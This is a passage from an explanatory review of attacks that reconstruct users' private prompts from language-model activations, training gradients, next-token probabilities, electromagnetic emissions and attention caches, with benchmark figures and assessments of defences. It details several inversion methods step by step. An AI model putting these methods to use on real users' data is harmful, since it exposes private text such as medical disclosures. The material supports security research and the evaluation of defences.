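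The activations also have to be accurate enough to tell the candidates apart. If two tokens matched at every position and the attacker had to follow up both, a 50-token prompt would leave 2⁵⁰ possibilities, or about 10¹⁵. But Thomas and colleagues nearly always found just one good match, even with their tolerance for small differences.

The search also needs an activation for every position, in a known order. The last activation alone may not identify the prompt. In the toy model, the prompts "b, c, a", "b, b, b" and "c, a, b" all end in 3.5, and only the earlier activations distinguish them. Such coincidences are extremely unlikely in real language models, but an attacker with only the last activation would still have to search through whole prompts, which is infeasible. Even if only one activation in the middle is missing, the attacker has to test pairs of tokens against the next one, which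 in GPT-2 means up to 2.5 billion pairs.

A server that continues a user's computation normally receives the activations at every position, because attention in its layers needs them. This search would not work on a dataset that keeps only the last activation of each prompt, though other attacks might.

Finally, the model must use causal attention. In a model like BERT, the attacker cannot check a guess for the first token without also guessing the rest, so the number of trials rises from V × N to V^N.

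## How do optimisation attacks recover long prompts from deep layers?

Token-by-token search tests real tokens one after another, whereas an optimisation attack usually starts with a wrong guess for the whole prompt and gradually improves all of it. The guess consists of embeddings because an embedding is a list of numbers and, unlike a token, can be changed slightly.

The attacker runs the guess through the model's layers and measures how far the resulting activations are from the observed ones. They then calculate the gradient, which is the rate at which this distance changes as each number in the guess changes. They move every number a small step in the direction that reduces the distance, repeat this process thousands of times, and then round each guessed embedding to the nearest real token.

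In the toy model from the previous section, where the tokens a, b and c have the codes 1, 2 and 4, the prompt "b, c, a" gives the activations 2, 5 and 3.5. Suppose the attacker guesses the code 3 at every position, although no token has that code. This guess gives the activations 3, 4.5 and 5.25, and their squared differences from the observed activations add up to 4.3. One small optimisation step changes the guessed codes to about 2.8, 2.9 and 2.7 and lowers the total to 2.8. If the attacker stops much later, at 2.1, 3.8 and 1.2, rounding each value to the nearest token code gives "b, c, a".

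Only one set of codes fits the toy activations exactly, so the optimisation steps lead to it. Prompts are much harder to recover from real models, and the first attack of this kind failed on them.

### Why the 2020 attack fails on large models

Congzheng Song and Ananth Raghunathan published that attack in 2020, when language models were far smaller. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score at each position. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the guessed embedding is the average of all the token embeddings, using those weights. The attack adjusts the scores, then picks the highest-scoring token at each position. When Qu and colleagues tried it on Llama-7B, it recovered 0.4 percent of the tokens from activations after 4 layers and none after 8 or 16.

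They trace the failure to vanishing gradients. If L is the distance to minimise, z the score of a token, s its weight, e its embedding and v the current average, then

∂L/∂z = s · (e − v) · ∂L/∂v

Llama-7B's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so the average weight is 1/32,000, and changing one score has almost no effect. Qu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the absolute values of the gradients for all the scores at one position add up to at most 4σ‖∂L/∂v‖. σ is the spread of the numbers in the embedding table, which the proof treats as random draws from a normal distribution. In Llama-7B, σ is about 0.025 and ‖∂L/∂v‖ is usually below 5, so the total is usually below 0.5, an average of less than 0.00002 per score.

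Small gradients may not be the whole explanation, since common optimisers such as Adam compensate for them by rescaling their steps. Dong and colleagues, who also recovered nothing with the 2020 attack, blame false minima, which are wrong guesses where the optimiser gets stuck because every small change makes the guess worse.

False minima can exist even if no two prompts share an activation, because the optimiser searches through vectors, most of which don't correspond to any token.

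### Keeping the guess close to real words

Qu and colleagues drop the scores and adjust the embeddings directly, which avoids the vanishing gradients. To steer clear of false minima, they add a penalty for straying from real tokens. Their attack minimises

‖F(v) − A‖² + λ Σᵢ minₜ ‖vᵢ − E(t)‖²

where v is the guess, F the layers that produced the observed activations A, and E(t) the embedding of token t. The first term measures the mismatch in activations. The second adds up the squared distance from each guessed embedding to the nearest real one, and λ sets how much this counts. Ideally, the penalty would measure the distance to the correct token, but the attacker doesn't know which one that is. If λ is too large, the optimiser neglects the activations and gets stuck again.

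After 2,000 steps, the attack converts the guess into tokens from left to right. At each position, it shortlists the ten tokens nearest to the optimised embedding and adds ten likely next tokens that a smaller language model, Llama-7B, predicts from the text recovered so far. The attack then appends each candidate to the recovered text, runs the result through the layers, and keeps the candidate whose activation is closest to the observed one.

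This final check is the token-by-token search from the previous section, with at most 20 candidates instead of the whole vocabulary. Qu and colleagues argue that checking every token would recover the prompt perfectly, but they considered this to require too much computation. Thomas and colleagues' attack makes it practical by trying the most likely tokens first.

In the main test, four participants split the 80 layers of Llama-65B. The attacker ran the last 20, so it received the activations after layer 60. On 150 airline reviews, the attack recovered 88.4 percent of the tokens. The best earlier method, a model trained to write out a text from its embedding, recovered 22.8 percent. That method uses the embedding only at the start of its output, so the output diverges from the original as the text gets longer. It was designed for single sentences, which makes it a fairly weak baseline for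 whole reviews.

Qu and colleagues also tested simpler versions of their own attack. The table gives the percentage of tokens recovered.

| | Round to the nearest token | Use shortlists and check activations |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust embeddings freely | 38.5 | 65.1 |
| Keep embeddings near real tokens | 54.9 | 88.4 |

Almost all the remaining errors occurred because the correct token was on neither shortlist. It was among the ten nearest embeddings 69.4 percent of the time and among the language model's proposals only 30.2 percent, but it was on at least one of the lists 89.5 percent of the time. The language model therefore supplied about two thirds of the tokens that the first list missed. These were often punctuation marks and words like "of", which are hard to tell apart by their embeddings but easy to predict from context. When the correct token was on either list, the activation check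 chose it 99.2 percent of the time. Doubling the length of the lists from ten to 20 hardly helped.

In both reconstructions that Qu and colleagues print, most of the errors are in the first few words, where the language model has little or no preceding text to work from. In the airline review, the opening is garbled, but the rest is almost perfect. The early mistakes did not garble the later text, probably because the optimisation had already produced a separate estimate for each position.

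The attack did slightly better on medical records and court cases than on the airline reviews, recovering 92.0 percent of the tokens in the medical records and 90.5 percent in the court cases. It recovered about 96 percent of names and other key terms in full in both sets, compared with 66 percent in the reviews. It also worked on two other large models, recovering 92.8 percent of the tokens in the reviews from Llama-2-70B and 88.9 percent from OPT-66B.

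### A search over basis vectors

Dong and colleagues (USENIX Security, August 2025) use different methods for shallow and deep layers. For shallow layers, their Embedding Recovery method also adjusts the embeddings directly, starting from zeros, to match the activations. It then rounds each embedding to the nearest token, without using a language model or checking the activations at the end. An optional penalty keeps the guessed embeddings, as a group, statistically similar to real ones.

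In deeper layers, this method's gradient can become too large, the opposite of the 2020 attack's problem. The gradient passes back through every layer, and each can enlarge it. By layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, its size had reached about 10¹², which makes small steps impossible.

For deep layers, Dong and colleagues therefore developed Token Basis Selection. It first applies a standard matrix method, singular value decomposition, to the embedding table to obtain a set of perpendicular directions called basis vectors. Any embedding is a weighted sum of these vectors, much as any point on a map is a certain distance east plus a certain distance north. The attack adjusts the weights z and computes the guess as

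v = α · arctan(zB)

where B holds the basis vectors. The arctan function levels off for large inputs, so with their setting of α = 5/π no number in the guess can exceed 2.5 in size. It also shrinks the gradient when a number gets close to that limit.

Dong and colleagues emphasise that the basis search adjusts about 4,000 numbers per token in Llama-3, compared with more than 120,000 scores in the 2020 attack. But Embedding Recovery also adjusts about 4,000 numbers per token, and it fails in deep layers where the basis search still works. The size of the gradients must therefore explain this failure more than the number of unknowns does.

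They compared the methods on 479 prompts of at most 63 tokens, using Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers. Token F1 combines the share of recovered tokens that are in the original prompt with the share of the prompt's tokens that the attack recovered. A perfect score is 100.

| Method | Layer | Token F1 | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 attack | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Embedding Recovery | 2 | 88.2 | 52.6% |
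| Embedding Recovery | 8 | 87.9 | 6.1% |
| Token Basis Selection | 8 | 82.6 | 48.2% |
| Token Basis Selection | 16 | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| Token Basis Selection | 24 | 75.3 | 27.4% |
| Token Basis Selection | 32 (last) | 56.0 | 4.0% |

At layer 8, Embedding Recovery has a higher F1 than Token Basis Selection but recovers far fewer prompts exactly, because it adds stray characters to otherwise correct text. At layer 16, its F1 falls to 7.6 on a sample of 200 prompts. Token Basis Selection gets a better F1 at layer 24 than at layer 16, so its results don't steadily worsen with depth. Dong and colleagues observed that the optimisation stopped improving earlier at layer 16, but they don't know why.

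### Prompts of hundreds or thousands of tokens

Dong and colleagues attacked the 25 longest prompts from each of four public datasets, using activations from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B. With the best settings, the average F1 was 97.9 for mental-health questions, 96.7 for medical questions, and 92.1 and 94.5 for two sets of programming tasks.

The attack recovered the longest prompt, a medical question of 4,112 tokens, with an F1 of 86.88. In the prompt, a man describes a sexually transmitted infection that he had hidden from his pregnant partner. The reconstruction contains scraps of other languages and misspells the name of his medication, but the diagnosis, the dates and the story are easy to read, so even an inexact copy reveals his secret.

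The attack recovered none of these long prompts exactly from Llama-3. It did much better on Qwen2.5-Coder, an Alibaba model specialised in programming, where it recovered between 40 and 64 percent of long programming prompts exactly, depending on the dataset and the distance measure, with an F1 above 99 in every case. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5, it recovered 12.9 percent exactly. The reported margins of error suggest that some of these tests used only ten or 20 prompts, so the percentages are rough. Dong and colleagues suspect that extra constants in Qwen's attention layers make the activations easier to invert, but did not test this.

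Many of the errors on Llama-3 were near misses. In one mental-health question, the attack recovered "boyfriend" instead of "friend" because it always picks the token with the closest embedding, and the correct token's embedding was the third closest. Qu and colleagues' final check would probably have corrected many such errors, since it compares activations rather than embeddings.

The results also depend heavily on the step size. On one set of programming tasks, making the steps five times larger reduced the F1 from 76 to 50. With still larger steps, the attack recovered a mental-health question as mostly unreadable text. On Llama-3.3-70B, the attack scored an average F1 of 88 on mental-health questions, compared with 79 on the 8-billion-parameter model with the same settings, but it took seven times as long and needed ten times as much memory.

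Gu, Ye and Liu (2026), in *From Prompts to Responses*, found that attacks that optimise a whole text at once become less accurate as the text gets longer. Their solution relies on causal attention, which lets the attacker optimise the first 50 embeddings on their own, hold them fixed, and move on to the next 50. A final round adjusts the whole text together.

Gu and colleagues tested this on fine-tuned models, assuming the attacker knew the first layers only as they were before fine-tuning. A small trained model provided the starting guess for the prompt. They scored the results with BLEU, which measures how many short sequences of words two texts share. Each reported score is the average for the prompt and the model's response. On general questions to Qwen2.5-7B, working in blocks raised the score from 0.81 to 0.99. On medical questions to the smaller Llama-3.2-3B, it lowered the score slightly,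 from 0.93 to 0.90. Shorter blocks recovered prompts more accurately but took longer. With blocks of one token, the method would become a form of token-by-token search.

### Does depth remove the text?

Every optimisation attack that researchers have tested at several depths tends to do worse in deeper layers, but the size of the effect varies greatly. Qu and colleagues' attack on Llama-65B lost less than six percentage points over 48 layers:

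| Layers before the attacker | Tokens recovered | Key terms recovered in full |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 93.2% | 77.3% |
| 32 | 91.0% | 69.5% |
| 48 | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| 64 | 87.5% | 65.5% |

Fan and colleagues saw a much steeper decline in Qwen3-0.6B. They recovered 98.9 percent of a general question's tokens after two layers and 69.8 percent after seven. But they had first set half the numbers in each activation to zero, because unaltered activations were too easy to invert to show a clear difference. Their figures therefore combine the effects of depth and zeroing.

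The drop to 4 percent exact recovery at the last layer of Llama-2 is more likely a failure of the optimiser than a loss of information. Dong and colleagues partly explain the decline by saying that deep layers hold less of the input text and more abstract concepts. But Thomas and colleagues' token-by-token search recovered nearly all prompts exactly even from deep layers, including the last one in Gemma-2-2B, which would be impossible if those layers had lost the wording. Moving the split point deeper makes some attacks slower and less accurate, but a company can't rely on this to remove the text.

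These precautions may not be necessary in shallow layers. Fan and colleagues' attack, ActInv, has no penalty, language model or activation check. It starts from the embeddings of random real tokens, adjusts them all together and rounds to the nearest token at the end. After five layers of Qwen3-8B, it recovered 99.5 percent of the tokens, compared with 98.5 percent for Qu and colleagues' attack and 88.3 percent for Token Basis Selection. The last comparison is a little unfair, because Dong and colleagues designed Token Basis Selection for deep layers, and their shallow-layer method is much closer to ActInv.

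Gu and colleagues' results suggest that such a simple attack does not work everywhere. In their tests, plain optimisation without their trained starting guess scored between 0.002 and 0.31. Their attacker had slightly wrong weights, and they measured distance differently, so small differences in set-up like these could explain the gap.

### Knowing when a recovery has failed

In July 2026, Słowikowski and Majewski published their study of the last layer of GPT-2 small, the source of the ten-token results in the first section. Their method combines the two kinds of attack. It works from left to right but optimises a continuous embedding at each position and chooses a real token only at the end. It tests the tokens nearest the embedding in order of distance and takes the first whose activation matches, or the nearest if none does.

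Even when the method chose the wrong token, the correct one was usually near the top of this list. Words like "the" are the hardest to recover because their embeddings are crowded together, so a tiny error in the optimised embedding can put a neighbour first. With 2,000 steps, the method recovered about 84 percent of the prompts exactly using up to 2,000 candidates, and 97.5 percent using up to 10,000. The larger list covers a fifth of GPT-2's vocabulary, so the most accurate setting partly relies on brute force.

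The study's most useful finding for an attacker is that they can tell whether a reconstructed prompt is correct, and where it first went wrong, without seeing the original. Słowikowski and Majewski ran each chosen token through the model and added up the squared errors between its activations and the observed ones. For prompts recovered exactly, the total stayed around 10⁻¹¹, which is rounding error. In failed recoveries, it jumped at the first wrong token and was about ten billion times larger by the end of the prompt.

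Any white-box attacker can get this signal by running the finished reconstruction through the model and comparing the activations, although the paper presents it as an advantage of its continuous method. Token-by-token search makes the same comparison for every guess. The signal is less clear if the attacker's weights differ from the victim's.

### Compared with token-by-token search

Neither approach is always faster. Słowikowski and Majewski ran the published code for SipIt on 100 of the same GPT-2 prompts. It recovered all of them exactly and took 0.65 seconds per token, while their own method took 17.8 or 30.6 seconds, depending on the setting. Fan and colleagues found the reverse on Qwen3-8B, where SipIt took 4.92 minutes per prompt and ActInv took 0.78. Both recovered about 99.7 percent of tokens. To save time, Fan and colleagues had cut each prompt to a tenth of its length, so their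 comparison used prompts of about four tokens instead of the original average of 36.

Fan and colleagues also argue that ActInv scales better to long prompts. They estimate that its computation grows with the square of the prompt's length, and SipIt's with the cube. But the cubic estimate holds only if the attacker recomputes the whole recovered text for every guess. Saving the intermediate results, as Thomas and colleagues do, reduces the growth to the square as well. Their search took about 2.4 seconds per token on Llama-3.1-8B, whereas ActInv took about 12 on full-length prompts to Qwen3-8B, though the hardware may have differed. Token-by-token search with a language model's guesses therefore looks better for recovering long, ordinary text from a causal model.

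Both approaches normally require the weights up to the split point and the activations at every position. *Rep2Text* (2025), a paper on recovering text from a single activation, describes the second requirement as a limitation of Dong and colleagues' attack. Optimisation also needs more memory than a search that only runs the model forwards, because the attacker must calculate gradients through all the layers.

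A wrong token in a left-to-right search can cause errors in everything after it, whereas joint optimisation tends to leave scattered mistakes in a readable text. An attacker could combine the two methods by drawing candidates from an optimised draft and checking them one by one, much as Qu and colleagues do.

Joint optimisation does not depend on token order, so an attacker could also try it on models like BERT, where token-by-token search is infeasible.

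## How much does the attacker need to see and know?

In the most accurate attacks so far, the attacker has the exact weights that produced the activations and an activation for every token. In split inference, the server often has both. Fan and colleagues assume that a company runs its own model but leaves the first few layers to the customer's device, so the company knows every weight even if the model is secret. With those weights, their attack needs no training text, only 2,000 optimisation steps. Larger models were no safer. In the Falcon family, the share of tokens recovered from patients' messages rose from 92.1 percent with 1 billion parameters to 99.1 percent with 10 billion.

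Other attackers see or know less. A volunteer in a shared network may not know a customer's private fine-tuning, and an outside auditor may not know any of the weights. Another may obtain only one activation instead of hundreds.

### When part of the weights is private

A customer of a network like Petals may combine a public model with a private set of LoRA weights, called an adapter. The adapter changes an original weight matrix W to W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 8,192 by 8,192, and B and A share an inner dimension of 16, the adapter for W has 262,144 numbers, compared with 67 million in W. A volunteer doesn't have the adapter for earlier layers, so they can't recompute the activations exactly.

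Qu and colleagues alternate between estimating the prompt and estimating the missing adapter. They first set the adapter to zero, which gives the public model, and recover a prompt with their white-box attack. They then hold this prompt fixed and adjust the adapter so that the prompt's activations move closer to the observed ones. They repeat both steps, using the improved adapter to recover the prompt again.

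Errors in the estimated prompt and the estimated adapter can hide each other. A 150-token prompt gives the attacker about 1.2 million numbers, but adapters like the one above, on one matrix in each of 60 layers, would have nearly 16 million parameters. Some adapter could therefore make a wrong prompt fit. Qu and colleagues start the adapter at zero and adjust it for only five iterations, which probably helps by keeping the estimate close to the public model.

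On Guanaco-65B, a chatbot fine-tuned from Llama-65B, the attack recovered 85.4 percent of the tokens in airline reviews and 59 percent of names and other key terms in full, compared with 88.4 and 66 percent for the white-box attack on Llama-65B itself. It also recovered about 90 percent of tokens on two fine-tuned models with 30 billion parameters. These scores don't show how much the adapter estimate contributed, because the fine-tuning may have changed the activations too little to affect the attack.

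The SipIt tests on GPT-2 suggested that an attacker can sometimes ignore the fine-tuning. With a different search, Politis and Pappas lost even less accuracy when they used the public weights instead of the exact ones. Token recovery at layer 6 fell only from 94.8 to 94.2 percent. But they had fine-tuned GPT-2 on only 128 passages of 32 tokens, so its weights can't have changed much. A public model that a company has trained further on millions of documents would probably be harder to attack this way.

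### Building a substitute for unknown weights

An attacker who knows none of the weights can first try to identify the public model the target came from. Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so most companies adapt an existing one, and the adapted model's activations stay close to the original's.

Dong and colleagues use this similarity to identify the original. For each public model, they train an autoencoder, a small network that compresses activations and then reconstructs them. It reconstructs activations well only if they resemble those in its training data. The attacker sends a set of ordinary prompts to the unknown model and checks which autoencoder reconstructs the resulting activations with the smallest error. If every error is large, the unknown model probably doesn't come from any of the candidates. In a test with descendants of Llama-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5, this method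 identified the right family almost every time.

The attacker then fine-tunes the public model until its activations match the target's on known text. The attacker knows the weights of this surrogate model, so they can run a white-box attack on it. Dong and colleagues fitted Llama-3 to two of its descendants, a medical model and Meta's Llama-3.1, using about 9,500 general-purpose examples. They then attacked activations from the middle layer. The table gives the best token F1 for each case.

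| Target and prompts | Unmodified Llama-3 | Fitted surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Medical model, mental-health questions | 32.1 | 43.4 |
| Llama-3.1, mental-health questions | 27.5 | 30.8 |
| Medical model, programming tasks | 18.6 | 29.6 |
| Llama-3.1, programming tasks | 15.6 | 16.7 |

The same attack scored about 91 on mental-health questions and 76 on programming tasks when it used similar settings and the exact weights of Llama-3. So knowing only the model's family was far from enough for this attack.

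Slightly wrong weights harm Qu and colleagues' attack much less, possibly because of its last step. Dong and colleagues optimise an embedding and then choose the nearest token, so a small shift in the embedding can lead to the wrong token. Qu and colleagues, like Politis and Pappas, run real candidate tokens through the layers and compare the resulting activations. Wrong weights shift all the candidates' activations in similar ways, so the right token can still be the closest match. This explanation is plausible but unproven, because the tests also differed in the amount of fine-tuning.

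An attacker who can submit unlimited prompts may not need a surrogate. Token-by-token search only requires running the model forwards, so the attacker could send each guess through the target and compare the resulting activation with the one they recorded. A 50-token prompt would take about 5,000 queries at roughly 100 guesses per token, the average in Thomas and colleagues' attack. Keeping the weights secret offers little protection if the attacker can freely use the layers.

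### Learning to translate activations into text

An attacker can train a second model, called a learned inverter, to translate activations back into text, instead of searching for each prompt separately. They send their own texts to the target model, record the activations each text produces, and train the inverter to predict the text from the activations. Training takes a lot of computation, but it only has to be done once. The inverter can then translate each new set of activations in a single run.

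Luo and colleagues built one of the simplest versions of this attack. They had found that the activation at a position depends much more on the token there than on earlier tokens, so activations of the same token form clusters even when the surrounding text differs. They therefore trained a classifier that takes one activation and picks the most likely token from the vocabulary, without using the rest of the sequence.

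When the attacker treats each position separately, a mistake at one token doesn't affect the next, the prompt can be any length, and the attack takes much less computing power than training another language model. The method also works on BERT, which token-by-token search does not.

Luo and colleagues tested prompt recovery on Llama-3.2, Phi-3.5, GPT-2 and BERT, with attackers who had different resources. With unlimited queries and training text from the same source as the victim's prompts, the classifier recovered more than 90 percent of the tokens in most settings. With synthetic examples added to the training data, it also passed 90 percent when the training text came from a different source, such as Wikipedia for prompts from Reddit. The weakest attacker, who had few queries and no collection of text, identified the prompt's key words by comparing its activations with known ones, then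 searched for the words between them. This typically recovered more than half of the tokens. All these attacks worked better on early layers than on late ones.

Dong and colleagues' inverter reads the whole sequence. It adapts T5, a Google model that researchers often use for translation. A small added network converts the target's activations into a form T5 can read, and T5 then writes out the prompt. They trained the inverter on short instructions and tested it on three sets of prompts to Llama-3.1.

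| Test prompts | Average length in tokens | Token F1 | Exact recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training text | 26 | 96.9 | 61.4% |
| General requests | 89 | 65.8 | 13.0% |
| Synthetic system prompts | 177 | 72.9 | 0% |

The inverter scored lower on the 89-token prompts than on the 177-token ones, so length can't be the only problem. It also matters how closely the prompts resemble the training text. Dong and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. For activations h, the most likely prompt x is the one that maximises

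p(h | x) · p(x)

where p(h | x) is how well the prompt explains the activations and p(x) is how likely the prompt was in the first place. An inverter learns its sense of p(x) from its training text. If it has seen mostly everyday conversation, it will tend to write everyday conversation.

In theory, p(x) should hardly matter, because almost certainly only one prompt produces a given set of activations. But an inverter only approximates the relation between text and activations, and where the approximation is poor, it defaults to phrases that were common in its training data.

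For longer prompts, Dong and colleagues trained the inverter on the same 9,500 general examples as the surrogate. On mental-health questions of up to about 1,000 tokens, it reached an F1 of 81.6, nearly twice the surrogate's best score. On programming tasks, it produced no meaningful text. On the larger Llama-3.3-70B, another inverter of this kind scored 90.8 on mental-health questions and 60.4 on programming tasks. So an attacker who knows what the victims write about has a large advantage. A pooled store could provide this advantage if some of its prompts were already known.

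The inverter also makes different mistakes from an optimisation attack. Its output is fluent and has no stray symbols, but it may leave out whole sentences, especially from the middle or end of the prompt. A reader could easily mistake the result for the complete prompt.

An inverter trained on one model may also work on related models. Dong and colleagues' inverter for Llama-3.1 scored 78.6 on mental-health questions put to Llama-3, so an attacker might not need to query the exact target model.

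### What training gradients add

During split fine-tuning, the server returns a gradient for each activation, which describes how small changes to that activation would affect the model's error. The user's device uses these gradients to update its own layers. In ordinary use of a finished model, the server returns only the results.

Gradients reveal text because the error depends on the correct next token. Let w_t be the row of numbers that the model uses to score token t, p_t the probability it gives that token, and y the correct next token. At the last activation, before the final scores, the negated gradient is

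w_y − Σ p_t w_t

which is the correct token's row minus the average of all the rows, weighted by the model's predictions. It therefore points towards the token that comes next in the private text. GPT-2 uses the same table for its embeddings and its scores, so the attacker can compare the negated gradient directly with the embedding of each token.

In October 2026, Politis and Pappas measured this effect with LLM-Attack Suite, the framework also used for the SipIt tests on Mistral. It has 64 modules covering many kinds of attack, and it records the activations and gradients once so that different attacks can run on the same data. A separate program scores the results. For this test, Politis and Pappas fine-tuned ten copies of GPT-2, split each after layer 3 or 6, and attacked 256 Wikipedia passages of 32 tokens.

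The attacker first learns a linear map from activations to embeddings, using 32 public passages. For each position, the map gives a shortlist of 32 tokens. A left-to-right search then runs these candidates through the attacker's copy of the layers and keeps the two partial texts whose activations match best. An attacker who also sees the gradients replaces half of each shortlist with tokens chosen using the previous position's gradient. The shortlists stay the same length, so the comparison shows what the gradients add. The table gives the recovery rates in percent.

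| Split after layer | Attacker's weights | Tokens, activations only | Exact, activations only | Tokens, with gradients | Exact, with gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Public | 97.39 | 43.13 | 98.29 | 55.51 |
| 3 | Exact | 97.81 | 51.41 | 98.72 | 66.13 |
| 6 | Public | 94.20 | 13.71 | 97.38 | 37.77 |
| 6 | Exact | 94.81 | 20.23 | 98.27 | 58.55 |

With public weights at layer 6, the gradients raised token recovery by only about three points but nearly tripled exact recovery, from 13.71 to 37.77 percent. They corrected about 55 percent of the wrong tokens, and many passages had no other errors. When Politis and Pappas swapped in gradients from other passages, or filled half of each shortlist with random tokens, recovery fell slightly below the result without gradients, so the improvement came from the information in the gradients.

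Using only the gradients, the attacker recovered 50 percent of the tokens at layer 6 but only 24 percent at layer 3. This fits the formula, because a gradient at layer 3 has passed back through more layers and lost more of its resemblance to the next token's embedding. Activations here, by contrast, are easier to invert near the start of the model. Moving the split deeper would therefore make the activations less useful to this attacker and the gradients more useful.

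Exact recovery understates how well these attacks work. With or without gradients, the attacker got the first token wrong in almost half of the reconstructions. In the test at layer 6 with public weights, these errors alone kept exact recovery below about 54 percent. In their companion study, Politis and Pappas found that about a third of the first-token errors were only a missing or extra space before the word, which a reader of the printed text would not notice.

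They also adapted BiSR, an earlier attack that drafts the text with a small learned inverter, then optimises the draft to match the gradients and activations. At layer 6, the inverter's draft had 91.7 percent of the tokens right. Optimisation raised this to 93.2 percent with public weights and 98.3 percent with exact weights. No attack was best in every setting.

Gradients can also undermine a defence that seems to work on activations. Politis and Pappas earlier audited a working split-training system that mixed decoy rows of numbers with the real ones. The system passed a privacy check that covered only outgoing activations. But decoy rows could receive gradients of exactly zero, and the returned gradients separated real rows from decoys in all 4,096 batches of the main test run.

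### The text matters, and so does the comparison

Politis and Pappas also ran a simpler attack on different kinds of text. This attack uses the linear map to pick the nearest token at each position, without a search. For comparison, they calculated how often an attacker would be right by always guessing the most common token.

| Text | Always guessing the most common token | Attack |
|---|---|---|
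| Synthetic clinical notes | 6.25% | 100% |
| Source code | 20.31% | 64.94% |
| Wikipedia | 2.64% | 63.25% |

Politis and Pappas generated the clinical notes from templates, so the perfect score on them is little evidence of how well the attack would work on real medical records. It does show how easily an attacker can recover standard forms and other repetitive text. The attack scored nearly the same on code and Wikipedia, but it beat simple guessing by more on Wikipedia, where guessing almost always fails.

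Attacks can recover more than 63 percent of the tokens in Wikipedia text. The same simple attack recovered 90 percent in 128-token passages, and the stronger attack with a search recovered 94 percent in short ones. The longer passages may have helped by giving the attacker more tokens to learn from.

A test of a defence needs an undefended control for a similar reason. If an attack recovers nothing from protected activations, the cause may be a good defence or a weak attack. The 2020 optimisation attack recovers almost nothing from Llama-7B even without a defence, so any defence tested against it would appear to work.

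LLM-Attack Suite therefore passes a defence only if the best attack does at most one percentage point better than simple guessing, in at least three runs, and a control attack of the same type succeeds without the defence. Otherwise, the defence fails or the suite reports insufficient evidence. Because the rule uses an upper estimate of the attack's success, an attack that barely works could still qualify as a control in a small test, as Politis and Pappas acknowledge.

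One defence passed by replacing each activation with 64 numbers from a fixed random formula. In a longer test, the attacker recovered over 81 percent of the tokens without this defence and less than 1 percent with it. But the attacker didn't know about the formula, and the protected model learned very little from its training, so a defence can pass the test without being useful.

Another defence, secret mixup, blends each activation with one from earlier training text, in a ratio of three to one. Exact recovery never rose above 1.5 percent, but the attacker still recovered between 83 and 91 percent of tokens. The blending protected names somewhat, with 48 to 66 percent recovered in full, compared with 67 to 97 percent without the defence. It did little to protect numbers, of which the attacker still recovered at least 94 percent. It also raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how badly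 it predicts text) by 27 to 32 percent. The attacker did not try to undo the blending in these tests, so a better-prepared one might recover more.

Politis and Pappas gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence in their compression tests. The device sent only 64, 128 or 256 numbers per token instead of 768, keeping the directions in which activations vary most. The attacker compressed every guess the same way and optimised the guess to match what the device had sent. Averaged over the three sizes, this recovered 67 percent of the tokens after layer 2, 51 percent after layer 6 and 19 percent after layer 11. Adding a step trained to hide the tokens made almost no difference. They don't list results for the same attack without the defence alongside these figures, so recovery may have fallen in deeper layers partly because the attack is weaker there even without the defence.

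### When there is only one list of numbers

Before researchers recovered text from the activations of large models, they recovered it from sentence embeddings, which search engines often use to represent the meaning of a whole text as a single list of numbers. The 2020 attack was designed for these embeddings and reached an F1 of 49.7 percent. Qu and colleagues' newer method reached 95.4 percent in the same setting. Vec2Text, from 2023, starts with a guess, computes its embedding, and repeatedly corrects the guess using the difference from the target embedding.

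A model's next-token probabilities also contain information about the prompt. The model multiplies its last activation h by an output table to get a score for each token, then turns the scores into probabilities. In Llama-3.2-1B, h has 2,048 numbers and there are 128,256 scores. Anyone with the output table and the exact probability of every token therefore has many more equations than unknowns, and can normally solve for h. If a service publishes only a few of the probabilities, a single answer is no longer enough to solve for h.

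Having the probabilities is still much less useful than having an activation at every position. In 2025, Dong and colleagues ran older inverters on the 479 short prompts from their white-box tests. An inverter that used next-token probabilities reached an F1 of 75.2 and recovered 25.4 percent of the prompts exactly. Another, which used only the model's written answers, reached an F1 of 75.9 and recovered 16.2 percent exactly. Their white-box attack on layer 2 recovered more than half of the prompts exactly.

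These inverters do badly on long texts. When Qu and colleagues tried the probability method on airline reviews, it recovered only 14.8 percent of the tokens. The answer-based inverter, given the answer to a 384-token question about a family conflict, produced a single vague sentence about coping with tension.

In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker may not need to receive any data from the victim's software. They ran Llama-3.2-1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a single-board computer, and held a magnetic probe under the board, directly below the processor. As the chip multiplies the last activation by the output table, its electromagnetic emissions vary with the numbers being multiplied. The multiplication takes about 22.5 milliseconds, long enough to record the emissions in detail.

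The researchers recorded 120,750 runs in which the model said one of 50 mostly medical words, and converted each recording into an image of its frequencies over time. They then trained an image-recognition network to estimate the activation's 2,048 numbers from the image. Multiplying the estimate by the public output table identified the right word from the whole vocabulary 94.3 percent of the time. For words outside the training set, the right word was among the top 100 in 67 percent of cases but never among the top five.

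To recover the prompt, they trained a T5 inverter on about 2.55 million pairs of prompts and single activations. Training required no physical measurements, because anyone can run the model and record its activations. Given activations estimated from the emissions, the inverter reproduced the keyword in 88.7 percent of 1,024 tests. It usually captured the instruction in different words. For example, it reconstructed a request to say "hello coping" and nothing else as a request to write the phrase once, with no extra words.

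This is weaker evidence of prompt recovery than it sounds, since every test prompt used the same short template. More importantly, the model was just about to output the keyword, so the activation had to represent that word. Consistent with this, Alhalawani and colleagues found that activations for the same word in different templates were more alike (average similarity 0.82) than activations for different words in the same template (0.71). The test therefore doesn't show whether the method could recover a detail from early in a long prompt.

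The laboratory conditions also made the attack easier. Alhalawani and colleagues fixed the processor's speed and used an electrical signal to mark when the multiplication began. A real attacker would have to find that moment in the recording and account for changes in the processor's speed. They would also need a similar device to collect training recordings from, because the network that estimated activations failed completely with 250 recordings per word and became reliable only with 1,000 or more.

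## What do stored and shared attention caches reveal?

Most services never hand raw activations to outsiders, but nearly all of them store KV caches, which the model computes directly from its activations. In each layer, the attention step multiplies the activation at every position by three fixed matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. When the model processes position i, it gives each position j up to i a weight proportional to

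exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

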